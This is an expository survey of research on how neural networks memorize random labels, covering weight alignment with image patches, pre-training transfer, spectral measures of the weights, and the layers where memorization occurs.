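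The argument fails for real labels. If trucks tend to have positive values of *x*₂ and ships negative ones, the flip produces a training set in which trucks tend to have negative values, and that set is less likely than the original.

The theorem also needs the Gaussian assumption, because data can have uncorrelated coordinates without being mirror-symmetric. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, state the theorem for inputs from any distribution with a given covariance. They argue informally that directions with more variance receive larger updates, but this does not replace the missing symmetry.

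The flip argument also depends on the optimizer. Gradient descent treats all directions alike, with or without momentum or weight decay. Maennel and colleagues list Adam among the optimizers that do this, but Adam scales each weight's step separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The flip argument still works for Adam in the example above, where the principal components are the coordinate axes, but not for image patches, whose principal components mix many pixels.

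### A score for misalignment

Real patches overlap and are not Gaussian, and real layers have a limited number of units, so in practice alignment can only be approximate. Comparing the angles between eigenvectors is an unreliable way to measure it when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. Maennel and colleagues trained two groups of 30 networks on random labels in the same way and calculated the principal components of the first-layer weights for each group. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were almost the same (0.107 and 0.104), and the fifth eigenvector of one group was a mixture of the fifth and sixth of the other. The plane containing both vectors was stable across the groups, although the vectors' directions within it differed.

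They therefore used a score that counts a wrong direction only to the extent that the variances differ. If the eigenvalues of Σₓ are all distinct and *v*₁, …, *v_d* are its eigenvectors, each of length 1, the misalignment is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\sqrt{(v_i^\top \Sigma_w v_i)\,(v_i^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} v_i)} - 1\right).$$

The first factor under the root is the variance of the weights along the data direction *vᵢ*. If *vᵢ* is also an eigenvector of Σ_w, with eigenvalue λ, the two factors are λ and 1/λ, so the term is zero. Otherwise their product is greater than 1.

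Let the data axes be the coordinate axes, and let the weights have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_w^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Along either axis the two factors are 2 and 2/3, with product 4/3, so *M* = 2 × √(4/3) − 2, or about 0.31. The score is 0 for any diagonal Σ_w. If the entries are 1.05 and 0.05 instead of 2 and 1, the eigenvectors still lie at 45 degrees to the data axes, but the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 1 instead of 3 and 1. The score then falls to about 0.002, because the weights are nearly isotropic and the direction of their axes has little effect on it.

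Maennel and colleagues tracked this score in a small CIFAR-10 network with one convolutional layer of 256 units and one fully connected layer. Throughout training on random labels, the weights' misalignment with the patches stayed much smaller than their misalignment with a randomly chosen set of perpendicular axes. The comparison is necessary because a low score alone could mean that the weights are still isotropic.

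### How data variances map to weight variances

Isotropic weights have the same variance in every direction. Every direction is therefore one of their principal components, and they are trivially aligned with any data. What training adds is a difference between directions. According to the proposition, this difference follows the axes of the data, so one function *f* is enough to describe it. For a principal component along which the data have standard deviation *σᵢ*, the function gives the standard deviation of the weights in the same direction:

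$$\tau_i = f(\sigma_i) = \sqrt{v_i^\top \Sigma_w v_i}.$$

If we knew *f*, we could predict the covariance of the trained first-layer weights from the images alone, but Maennel and colleagues could only measure *f*. They trained fully connected networks on Gaussian inputs with 30 components, whose variances ranged from 0.1 to 3.0. As the variance of the data increased, the variance of the weights first rose and then fell. In other setups they saw only the rise or only the fall.

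They explain the shape informally as the result of two opposing effects. The rise occurs because each update adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so directions in which the inputs vary more receive larger changes, as if they had a higher learning rate.

Averaged over the weights, the variance of a unit's weighted sum is Σᵢ *τᵢ*²*σᵢ*². In 5-by-5 patches from CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is 12.3 and the next is only 1.45. Even with equal weights in all directions, the leading component would contribute more than eight times as much as the second, and its share would be even larger if *f* kept rising. Maennel and colleagues speculate that *f* falls because gradient descent limits the weight on the leading direction so that information from the others can get through. They don't prove this, and the exact form of *f* remains an open question.

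On real images the curve has the same general shape but is less smooth. An experiment investigated why by starting with artificial Gaussian patches and making them more realistic one step at a time. Replacing the Gaussian patches with real ones, shuffled among images so that neighbors no longer fitted together, changed the curve very little. Restoring the original images changed it noticeably, and letting the patches overlap changed it further. The departure from the ideal case therefore comes mainly from correlations between neighboring patches, while the non-Gaussian distribution of single patches matters little.

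### Faster training on the next task

Memorizing random labels might help a network with a later task if it teaches the first layer something about images. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images. With suitable settings, this pre-training sped up learning on the second set, whether its labels were real or random, but final test accuracy on real labels was somewhat lower than without pre-training.

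Training makes weights larger, and the size of the weights affects how fast a network learns. This doesn't explain all of the speed-up, because some of it remained when the researchers shrank each layer's weights back to their original overall size before the second task.

They then tested whether alignment could explain the speed-up in a small network with one convolutional layer. They replaced the pre-trained filters (the weight lists of the convolutional units) with new ones drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave the same speed-up to within measurement error, so the benefit came from the statistics of the layer as a whole rather than from any particular filter.

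In a network with three convolutional layers, they skipped random-label training and built the filters from the images. For the first layer, they used the 16 leading eigenvectors of the patch covariance and gave somewhat less weight to the largest. They then passed the training images through this layer and built the second layer's filters from the leading eigenvectors of the covariance of the resulting activations. They built the third layer the same way. The table compares these networks with ones that took the same layers from random-label pre-training. It lists accuracies in percent after training on real CIFAR-10 labels.

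| Source of the starting filters | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 31 | 31 | 58 | 53 |
| Data eigenvectors, first layer | 34 | 33 | 61 | 55 |
| Data eigenvectors, first two layers | 38 | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| Data eigenvectors, all three layers | 41 | 40 | 68 | 56 |
| Random-label pre-training, first layer | 37 | 34 | 70 | 51 |
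| Random-label pre-training, first two layers | 39 | 37 | 75 | 53 |
| Random-label pre-training, all three layers | 41 | 39 | 78 | 57 |

The constructed filters perform as well as the pre-trained ones after 100 steps, and they match them on test accuracy with all three layers. But after 1,000 steps the pre-trained network fits 78% of its training labels and the constructed one only 68%. Pre-training therefore seems to have added something beyond the leading axes of the data, although Maennel and colleagues conclude that the two sets of filters perform equally well.

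The choice of axes matters. Using the 16 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues gave an accuracy of only 14–15% after 100 steps, less than half that of an ordinary random start. But changing the weighting of the 16 leading eigenvectors made little difference once two or three layers used them.

Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varied settings, and found that pre-training on random labels often sped up learning and rarely slowed it. In one of the two ImageNet series, only the residual networks benefited. These were the only networks whose weights the researchers had not shrunk back to their original size, because it was unclear how to do so without changing the predictions, so weight scale could explain the whole effect in that series.

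### How much of the effect is weight scale?

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that training first on a small, randomly labeled dataset can speed up later learning simply by enlarging a later layer's weights. In a two-layer network, the gradient for a first-layer unit is proportional to the weight on that unit's output. If the output weights start out tiny, the first layer hardly changes until they have grown.

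Random labels can make a unit's output weight grow by chance. Over *N* examples, the unit's output and a random label of +1 or −1 have a chance correlation of about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. Training repeatedly on the same examples pushes the output weight in the same direction at each step, and the push is stronger when the dataset is small. Liu and colleagues proved in a simplified model that this shortens training. They also saw the effect in experiments where the label was the product of a few of the inputs, each +1 or −1. The growth of the output weights and the later speed-up depended on the size of the first dataset and hardly at all on whether its labels were true or random. With better-chosen starting scales for each layer, the advantage of small datasets disappeared on this task.

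Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured how scale and structure contribute to this transfer in a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers and a final classifier. They summarized each training run by when its accuracy rose fastest. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each additional epoch spent memorizing one set of random labels saved about one epoch on the next set. This roughly held even when the two sets contained different images.

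To find the source of the pre-training benefit, the researchers kept one type of weight from the pre-trained network and reset the rest. Keeping only the classifier layer helped a good deal, but its weights had grown almost 24-fold, and the benefit vanished when they were shrunk back. Keeping only the convolutional layers also helped. Those weights had grown by just 14%, and undoing this growth made almost no difference, so their contribution had to come from their structure rather than their size.

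Yu and Guth then separated the covariance of the convolutional weights from everything else in them. A layer's weight matrix *W*, with one row per unit, can be factored as *W* = *USV*ᵀ. The covariance depends only on *S* and *V*, while *U* describes how individual units combine the principal directions. The benefit of pre-training disappeared when they kept *U* and reset the covariance. When they kept the covariance instead, part of the benefit remained, mainly the part gained early in pre-training. This fits the table above, where filters built from the data's axes matched pre-training at first and later fell behind.

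Another experiment is harder to reconcile with alignment. Yu and Guth pre-trained the network on images in which every pixel had a random color, and this also sped up the memorization of random labels on natural images. For some lengths of pre-training, an epoch on noise saved more than an epoch of later training. Independent random pixels have the same variance in every direction, so their covariance contains none of the principal directions of natural images. The benefit therefore can't come from learning those directions in advance, although part of it was again in the covariance of the convolutional weights. The benefit was smaller when they drew new noise images every epoch. When they instead pre-trained on the same natural images with new random labels every epoch, the network was slower than one without pre-training.

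Something similar happens within a single training run. Attri and Guth found that larger training sets take fewer passes to memorize. Their fitted curve gives about 59 passes for 3,125 randomly labeled images and 36 for the full 50,000, even though the added images carry no information about the labels of the others. Larger sets also took fewer passes when the pixels were random. But a larger set means more weight updates per pass, and when the researchers kept that number about constant, the advantage for random pixels disappeared at larger sizes. Memorizing one example may therefore help with the next partly through a general change in the state of the network, unrelated to the content of the images.

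### When later units stop responding

Pre-training on random labels can also slow a network's learning on a new task. Maennel and colleagues saw this with the same VGG16 design when they used slightly larger starting weights, 50 random classes instead of 5, and 80 epochs of pre-training instead of 120. They attribute the slowdown to units in the later layers, which specialized during pre-training so that each responded to fewer held-out images. When the network switched to the new task, activity in the later layers dropped abruptly and never recovered.

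A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is negative for every image always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it stops learning. Later layers are vulnerable because their inputs come from other ReLUs and can't be negative, so an update that lowers all of a unit's incoming weights lowers its sum for every image.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes such updates just after a change of task. A small network memorized one set of random MNIST labels and then trained on a new set. Early in the new training, many gradients pushed against all of a unit's incoming features at once, and the number of dead units rose sharply. Changing only 1% of the labels did little harm, but larger changes did more. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that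 networks keep more of their ability to learn when the task changes gradually.

Maennel and colleagues tested their explanation by widening the fully connected layer of a small network from 64 units to 128 and 1,024. The slowdown shrank, as expected if too few units were working. But widening a layer also helps training in other ways, and the researchers did not revive the inactive units to see whether learning recovered. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites evidence that the number of dead units does not reliably show how much of its ability to learn a network has lost, and that this loss can have several independent causes. Inactive units are therefore a likely cause of the slowdown, but perhaps not the only one.

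The early layers adapt to the images in a way that is useful for any labels, while the later layers adapt to the particular labels. Whether pre-training helps or hurts depends on the balance between these effects. Other evidence also indicates that memorization happens mainly in later layers.

### Do random labels teach useful features?

A network can train faster without having learned features that are good for recognizing objects. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks by testing whether images with similar hidden activations in one also have similar activations in the other. For each image, they found its nearest neighbor in network A and that neighbor's rank by closeness in network B. The score is twice the average rank divided by the number of images, so an average rank of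 100 among 2,000 images gives 2 × 100/2,000 = 0.1. If the two networks have nothing in common, the average rank is about 1,000 and the score is about 1. The score can change when A and B are swapped, and the network that better predicts the other's neighbors is the more informative one.

In very large networks, activations learned from fully random labels were less informative than those of a network with random, untrained weights, and they led to more test errors. Memorization had moved the weights far from their starting values and made the activations worse for classification. Moderate label noise did much less harm. Large networks trained with it had hidden activations almost as informative as those of networks trained on correct labels, and the noise mainly affected the output scores.

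Luo and Shen report a more favorable result for transformers. They took GPT-2, a language model, gave it a new input layer for images, and trained it on images with random labels to help adapt it from text to vision. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations with the real labels. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 35.0% with the random-label stage and 17.4% without it, and the stage improved accuracy by at least 12 points at every learning rate and weight decay they tried. These accuracies are still low. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, the method reached 33.4%, while DINO, an established method for training vision networks without labels, reached 62.2% with a different architecture.

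The two results have different baselines. Luo and Shen started with weights that had adapted to text, and almost any training on images could help such a network process pixels. Umar and colleagues compared their networks with random weights, which preserve much of the information in an image when the network is wide enough. Maennel and colleagues mainly measured the speed of later training, which can improve even if the pre-trained activations are a poor basis for classification.

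Pre-training on text also made it easier for GPT-2 to memorize random image labels. With the same training procedure, the pre-trained GPT-2 fitted 93.9% of random CIFAR-10 labels, while a GPT-2 with random starting weights fitted only 34.2%.

### The same alignment with real labels

Networks trained on real labels show the alignment too. In the small CIFAR-10 network of Maennel and colleagues, the misalignment between first-layer weights and patches stayed very low with both kinds of labels, and the mapping from data variances to weight variances rose and then fell in a similar way. The proof does not cover real labels, but Maennel and colleagues point out that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of the label. A few blue pixels could belong to the sky behind an airplane or the water around a ship. At that scale, real labels are almost as uninformative as random ones, so training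 the first layer is much the same problem in both cases.

We therefore cannot use alignment to tell whether a network has memorized its labels or learned a rule. But alignment does show that a memorizing network differs from the lookup table that Zhang and colleagues constructed, which takes no account of how the images vary. A signature that separates memorizing from generalizing networks has to come from another property of the weights. One candidate is rank, roughly the number of directions in which a layer's weight matrix acts strongly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones.

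## Can the weights alone show that a network has memorized?

The weights alone can show memorization to some extent. Among networks of one design trained on one dataset, a few numbers calculated from the weights closely track the share of training labels that are random. But these numbers are poor predictors of which of several networks trained on correct labels will generalize best. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), by the independent researcher Loftus, reports the most direct test, on small image classifiers.

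All of these numbers come from the spectrum of a weight matrix, which is its list of eigenvalues. The spectrum records how strongly the layer acts along each of the weights' principal components, but not the directions of those components, which are needed to measure alignment with the data.

### What a random layer looks like

Let *W* be a layer's weight matrix, with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is no larger than *m*. Its spectrum consists of the *n* eigenvalues of

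$$S = \frac{1}{m} W^\top W.$$

Before training, the entries of *W* are independent random numbers with some variance *σ*². Since no direction is special, one might expect every eigenvalue to equal *σ*². But columns of random numbers are slightly correlated by chance, so some directions end up with more variance than others. For large matrices, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the resulting distribution of eigenvalues:

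$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{m}.$$

The density is zero outside the two edges. The first weight matrix of Loftus's MNIST network is 784 by 512, so *γ* is 0.65 and the edges lie at 0.04*σ*² and 3.27*σ*². An eigenvalue well above the upper edge is an outlier, a sign that training has changed the layer in that direction. The outlier fraction is the share of such eigenvalues:

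$$f_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{number of } \lambda_i > \lambda_+}{n}.$$

Loftus takes *σ*² from the untrained weights, so the outlier fraction also rises if the weights grow. Doubling every weight in an untrained layer of this shape would quadruple the eigenvalues and push almost half of them past the old edge, without adding any structure.

### Effective rank and the tail index

Two other measures don't depend on the overall size of the weights. Effective rank describes how evenly the variance is spread over the directions:

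$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to *n*, when all *n* eigenvalues are equal. The cigar-shaped cloud in the introduction, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, has an effective rank of 1.38. Loftus divides the effective rank by *n*, so the maximum is 1.

The tail index describes only the largest eigenvalues. If their density falls off as a power law, the index is the exponent *α*, which we can estimate from the *k* eigenvalues above some cutoff:

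$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{\min})}.$$

A small index means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. Loftus applies the Hill estimator to the top tenth of the eigenvalues. This estimator omits the 1 that is added when calculating *α*, so its values are about one lower than *α*. About 23% of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than twice the cutoff for the top tenth when the Hill value is 2.1, compared with 9% when it is 3.5.

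*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) proposed the tail index as a measure of quality. Small or old networks had mostly random-looking spectra with a few outliers, but in large image classifiers such as AlexNet the eigenvalues tailed off gradually, with no clear edge. Reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 in a miniature AlexNet produced the whole range of spectra, and test accuracy rose as the tails got heavier.

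The index is attractive because it requires no data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, calculated it for hundreds of published models. Within a series of related models, the index weighted by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue predicted test error well, but it did not always beat that logarithm alone. Among six VGG networks, the weighted index explained 92% of the variance in test error and the logarithm explained 98%. Among 19 residual networks, the weighted index explained 89% and the logarithm 74%. These comparisons do not test for memorization, because they rank models that were trained to perform well.

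### True and shuffled labels

Loftus trained a fully connected MNIST network on either true or shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 99%. Test accuracy was 98.3% with true labels and 9.9% with shuffled labels. The table describes the input layer.

| Measure | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier fraction | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index (Hill) | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
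| Effective rank, divided by *n* | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best-fitting Marchenko-Pastur curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Weight growth cannot explain the result in the last row, because that measure fits *σ*² separately for each network. The differences also persisted when Loftus compared the networks at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of epochs. This control is useful but does not equalize the number of updates.

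The next experiment varied the share of random labels from 0% to 100% in 21 steps, with three networks at each step. Loftus fitted a straight line to predict test accuracy from the tail index of the second weight matrix. Each fit used 20 of the noise levels and was tested on the one left out. The predictions had an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The R² was 0.750 for effective rank and 0.149 for the best measure based on the overall size of the weights.

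Loftus argues that the signal is strongest at a bottleneck, the layer that compresses its input most while still having at least about 50 eigenvalues. The second and third matrices both halve the number of units, so this rule doesn't single out the second. In an 18-layer residual network, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer rather than the tail index. That result used only six noise levels, and with many layers and several measures to choose from, some combination could easily fit six points well.

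Loftus also tested whether a detector calibrated on random labels works on human mistakes, using CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabeled. The detector correctly estimated 0% noise for clean labels. For labels combined from several annotators, about 9% of which are wrong, the estimate had an error of 3%. For the worst annotators' labels, about 40% of which are wrong, the estimate was too low, with an error of 9%. People tend to confuse similar classes such as cats and dogs, so their mistakes are partly predictable and the network may not have to memorize all of them.

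The detector uses only weights, but calibrating it requires training several networks of the same design on labels with known noise, so it cannot assess an unfamiliar network by itself. The evidence also comes from one author and small networks. Loftus leaves open whether the detector works on larger models, such as vision transformers and language models.

### Why unrelated labels take more directions

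Loftus explains the outliers by the rank of the changes that training makes to the weights. When gradient descent updates a layer for one example, it adds a rank-one matrix, the product of the layer's input and its units' error signals. If thousands of truck pictures need similar changes, their updates add up along the same few directions, so ten classes need only about ten directions, or a small multiple of that. With random labels, the changes for one picture help little with another, so each example can add its own direction until the layer has none left.

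A new direction produces an outlier only if the change is strong enough. In random matrix theory, the threshold for a rank-one change of strength *θ* is *σ*²√*γ*. The MNIST input layer has 33 outliers with true labels, about three per class, and 389 out of a possible 512 with shuffled labels, which roughly fits the argument.

Gradient descent tends to do this, but memorization does not require it. Zhang and colleagues constructed a network that acts as a lookup table. All its hidden units share one projection of the image, so its first weight matrix has rank one.

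Gradients provide more direct evidence. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, the peak effective rank of the last-layer gradients rose from 28.9 with clean labels to 97.1 when 60% of the labels were wrong. The researchers also removed examples one at a time to see which contributed most to the rank. On CIFAR-10N, about 94 of the top 100 were mislabeled. But this measurement depends on when it is taken, and it requires the training data as well as the weights.

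David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, includes experiments on the weights of a fully connected network, VGG, and an LSTM (a network for sequences such as speech), each trained on true or random labels. Yunis and colleagues kept the learning rate constant because lowering it over time could affect the two groups differently. In all three designs, the middle layers had higher effective rank with random labels. The LSTM did not fit its random labels completely, so only the fully connected network and VGG allow a comparison at nearly equal training accuracy.

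They also measured whether neighboring layers fit together. Each layer has a list of input directions and matching output directions, ordered by how strongly it acts on them. If *u_j* is the *j*th output direction of one layer and *v′_j* the *j*th input direction of the next, both of length 1, the agreement is

$$A_{jj} = |u_j^\top v'_j|.$$

A value of 1 means that the previous layer's *j*th strongest output direction is exactly the next layer's *j*th strongest input direction. For two random directions in 512 dimensions, the value would average about 0.04. With true labels, the strongest directions in the middle layers of the fully connected network came to agree and stayed that way, while with random labels the agreement appeared early and then disappeared. The agreement is surprising because the ReLU between the layers could have destroyed it. The pattern was similar but weaker in VGG.

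However, low rank doesn't prove that a network has learned a general rule. Yunis and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models, so a low value may come from the weight decay setting.

### When effective rank gives opposite answers

The effective ranks of memorizing and generalizing networks differ, but not always in the same direction.

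| Layer | True labels | Random or shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, input layer (Loftus) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network, dense layer (Loftus) | 0.691 | 0.933 |
| Middle layers of three designs (Yunis and colleagues) | lower | higher |

Yunis and colleagues define the measure differently from Loftus. They use the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and report the entropy without taking its exponential. But this difference can't explain why Loftus's own two layers gave conflicting results.

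A likely reason is that effective rank measures how even the spectrum is, not how many directions training has changed. If a layer starts with ten eigenvalues of 1 and training raises one of them to 5, the effective rank falls from 10 to 7.9. If training instead raises five of them to 20, the effective rank falls to 6.1, even though training has changed five times as many directions. The MNIST input layer resembles the second case, since it has many more outliers and a lower effective rank after memorization.

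The dense layer differs because memorization hardly changed it. Its effective rank was 0.984 before training and 0.933 after training on shuffled labels, and its tail index of 6.1 was still close to that of a random matrix. Its high rank is mostly left over from random initialization. The convolutional layers changed more. The deepest one had 84% outliers after training on shuffled labels and 49% after training on true labels.

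A network that generalizes poorly can have a higher or a lower tail index than one that generalizes well. Shuffled labels gave the higher value in both of Loftus's layers, but in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found a loss of generalization in which the index fell. They trained a small network on 1,000 correctly labeled MNIST images for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy started low, rose, and then fell to about 50% in the run they plotted, while training accuracy stayed perfect. On the *α* scale, the average index fell from 4.0 in the first phase to 2.9 in the second and 1.1 in the last. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the index instead rose during the late collapse.

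The main test for the late collapse is to shuffle the entries within each weight matrix and check for outliers again. Shuffling destroys any pattern among the entries, so the remaining outliers must come from the values themselves, such as a few huge weights. The first layer had no such outliers in the first two phases and an average of 7.5 in the last. The test does not detect the early phase, when the network had fitted its training images but did not yet generalize.

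### Correct labels and different training settings

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warned against judging a generalization measure by varying the share of random labels, because this changes the dataset artificially and the conclusions may not carry over to ordinary training.

The rank argument explains how this can happen. In Loftus's MNIST network, shuffling the labels raises the number of outliers from 33 to 389 and lowers test accuracy from 98% to 10%. In that comparison, any measure that depends on the number of directions will appear to predict accuracy. Networks trained on correct labels all learn the same ten digits and need a similar number of directions. They differ in learning rate, width or weight decay, each of which can affect the spectrum and test accuracy in different ways.

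Jiang and colleagues therefore kept the labels correct and varied seven settings, with three values each. This gave 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, which they trained to about the same loss, and repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. For each of more than 40 measures, they compared networks in pairs and calculated Kendall's *τ*:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

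A measure based on the layers' largest singular values had a *τ* of −0.537, so it ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. In theory, a smaller value of this measure should go with a smaller generalization gap. One of the best measures, with a *τ* of 0.484, was based on how much one can disturb the weights, relative to their size, before training accuracy falls.

Even a positive *τ* can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, breaking ties at random, would score 0.362. Its score fell to 0.11 when they compared networks that differed in one setting at a time and averaged over the seven settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter standard to 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of conditions.

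Loftus ran a similar test on the tail index, with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, all with clean MNIST labels. The tail index's leave-one-out R² fell from 0.984 to 0.167. The overall size of the weights did slightly better, at 0.219, and effective rank did worse, at 0.094. Test accuracy on MNIST ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes prediction harder, but the measures were also weak on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%. The area under the ablation curve had ranked settings much better on correctly labeled CIFAR-10, but calculating it requires training images.

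Training settings can even change how a measure responds to label noise. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) examined the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. In a 50-layer residual network, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the direction in which the path norm changed as label noise increased. Loftus used a single learning rate in the label-noise experiments, so the calibrated detector might fail on networks trained with a different one.

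Mathematics also limits what the weights can show. Suppose two rules agree on every training example but differ on most other inputs. A network that has learned one of them will generalize well if that rule is the true one and badly if the other is. The weights and training data are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem based on this kind of ambiguity. It applies when the training set is at most half as large as the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can label in every possible way. Any estimate of test error from the training set and the learned network is then off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for nearly half of all combinations of training procedure and data distribution. An estimate can still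 be accurate for a particular procedure and kind of data, and Loftus's detector is calibrated for such a case.

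## Why was memorization thought to happen in the last layers?

Researchers placed memorization in the last layers because random labels first become visible there in a network's activations. In earlier layers, a photograph of a horse labeled "ship" in training still has activations like those of other horses. Its activations become similar to those of other images labeled "ship" only near the output. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured this in detail in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, and *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) still cites their work as evidence that memorization occurs in the later layers. Several other measurements agree. But these measurements show where a random label becomes readable, and the network may have stored the information behind it elsewhere.

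### Sorting the same images by two labels

Stephenson and colleagues trained three convolutional designs on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, stopping when training accuracy exceeded 99% or after 1,000 epochs. In the main experiment, they gave half the images random labels, then compared four groups of images.

| Group | Label during training | Label used in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | true | true |
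| Permuted | random | random |
| Restored | random | true |
| Test | none (unseen images) | true |

The permuted and restored groups contain the same images with the same activations, sorted by different labels. The restored classes will be easy to separate if a layer groups the images by what they show, while the permuted classes will be easy to separate if it groups them by the labels the network had to memorize.

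Some randomly labeled images get their true label by chance, and the researchers kept these images in the permuted group. If they had removed them, the label "clock" in that group would always mean that the image did not show a clock, and the network could learn something from that without memorizing.

### How separable are the classes?

The researchers recorded a layer's activations for 50 images from each of the 100 classes, so that each class formed a cloud of 50 points. They call these clouds manifolds. To measure how separable they are, imagine assigning each whole cloud at random to one of two sides and looking for a flat boundary between the sides. This gets easier as the number of features (the coordinates of the points) grows. The manifold capacity is

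$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N},$$

where *P* is the number of clouds and *N* is the number of features at which a boundary exists for about half of the random assignments. If the 50 points in each cloud have nothing in common, the capacity is 2/50 = 0.04, and separating 100 clouds takes 2,500 features. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2 and 50 features are enough.

Three properties of the clouds determine the capacity. The radius is the size of a cloud and the dimension is the number of directions in which it spreads, in both cases counting only what matters for placing the boundary. The center correlation describes how far the centers of different clouds lie in similar directions. Smaller values of all three mean higher capacity. For ball-shaped clouds in random positions, with radius *R* relative to the distance of the center from the origin and dimension *D*, the theory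 gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \int_{-\infty}^{R\sqrt{D}} \frac{(R\sqrt{D} - t)^2}{1 + R^2}\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dt.$$

With *R* = 1 and *D* = 40, the capacity is about 0.05, hardly above the minimum. Reducing the dimension to 10 raises it to 0.18, and halving the radius as well raises it to 0.36.

### Early layers keep the true classes

The clearest results come from VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Stephenson and colleagues first examined it at the epoch with the best test accuracy. The capacity of the unpermuted, restored and test classes rose with depth, even though the network was being trained to give the restored images other labels. The capacity of the permuted classes stayed near the minimum in every layer. At this stage the network assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true class.

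By the end of training, the network had memorized the random labels. The capacity of the permuted classes now rose sharply from the twelfth convolutional layer onward, as their radius and dimension fell. In the same layers, the restored classes became harder to separate than before. The earlier layers had hardly changed and still grouped the mislabeled images by their true class.

In an 18-layer residual network, the random labels emerged only in the last two layers examined. This happened on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although the network had memorized only some of the Tiny ImageNet labels. In AlexNet, the effect was weaker and appeared in the last three layers examined. In a small network, the "last layers" can include most of the network. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on artificial data, the permuted classes began to separate after the second layer.

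Collins and colleagues had also found that partly random labels mainly affected the later layers, but that fully random labels changed earlier layers too. Stephenson and colleagues saw no such shift. The permuted classes stayed near the minimum in the middle convolutional layer of all three designs at every noise level.

### Rewinding one layer

If memorization happens in the last layers, undoing their late training should reverse it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by rewinding, which means resetting one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training and leaving the other layers unchanged. In the VGG-16 trained for 1,000 epochs, rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of the best value reached during training (the value early stopping would have given).

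The three fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer kept their final weights, so those weights alone were not enough to spoil the predictions. They did so only when combined with the output that the convolutional layer had learned to produce.

The other designs gave similar results. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost test accuracy. In the residual network, rewinding either of the last two layers helped, and the final layer gave the best result when the researchers returned it to its random starting weights, which means that its 1,000 epochs of training had, on balance, reduced accuracy on unseen images.

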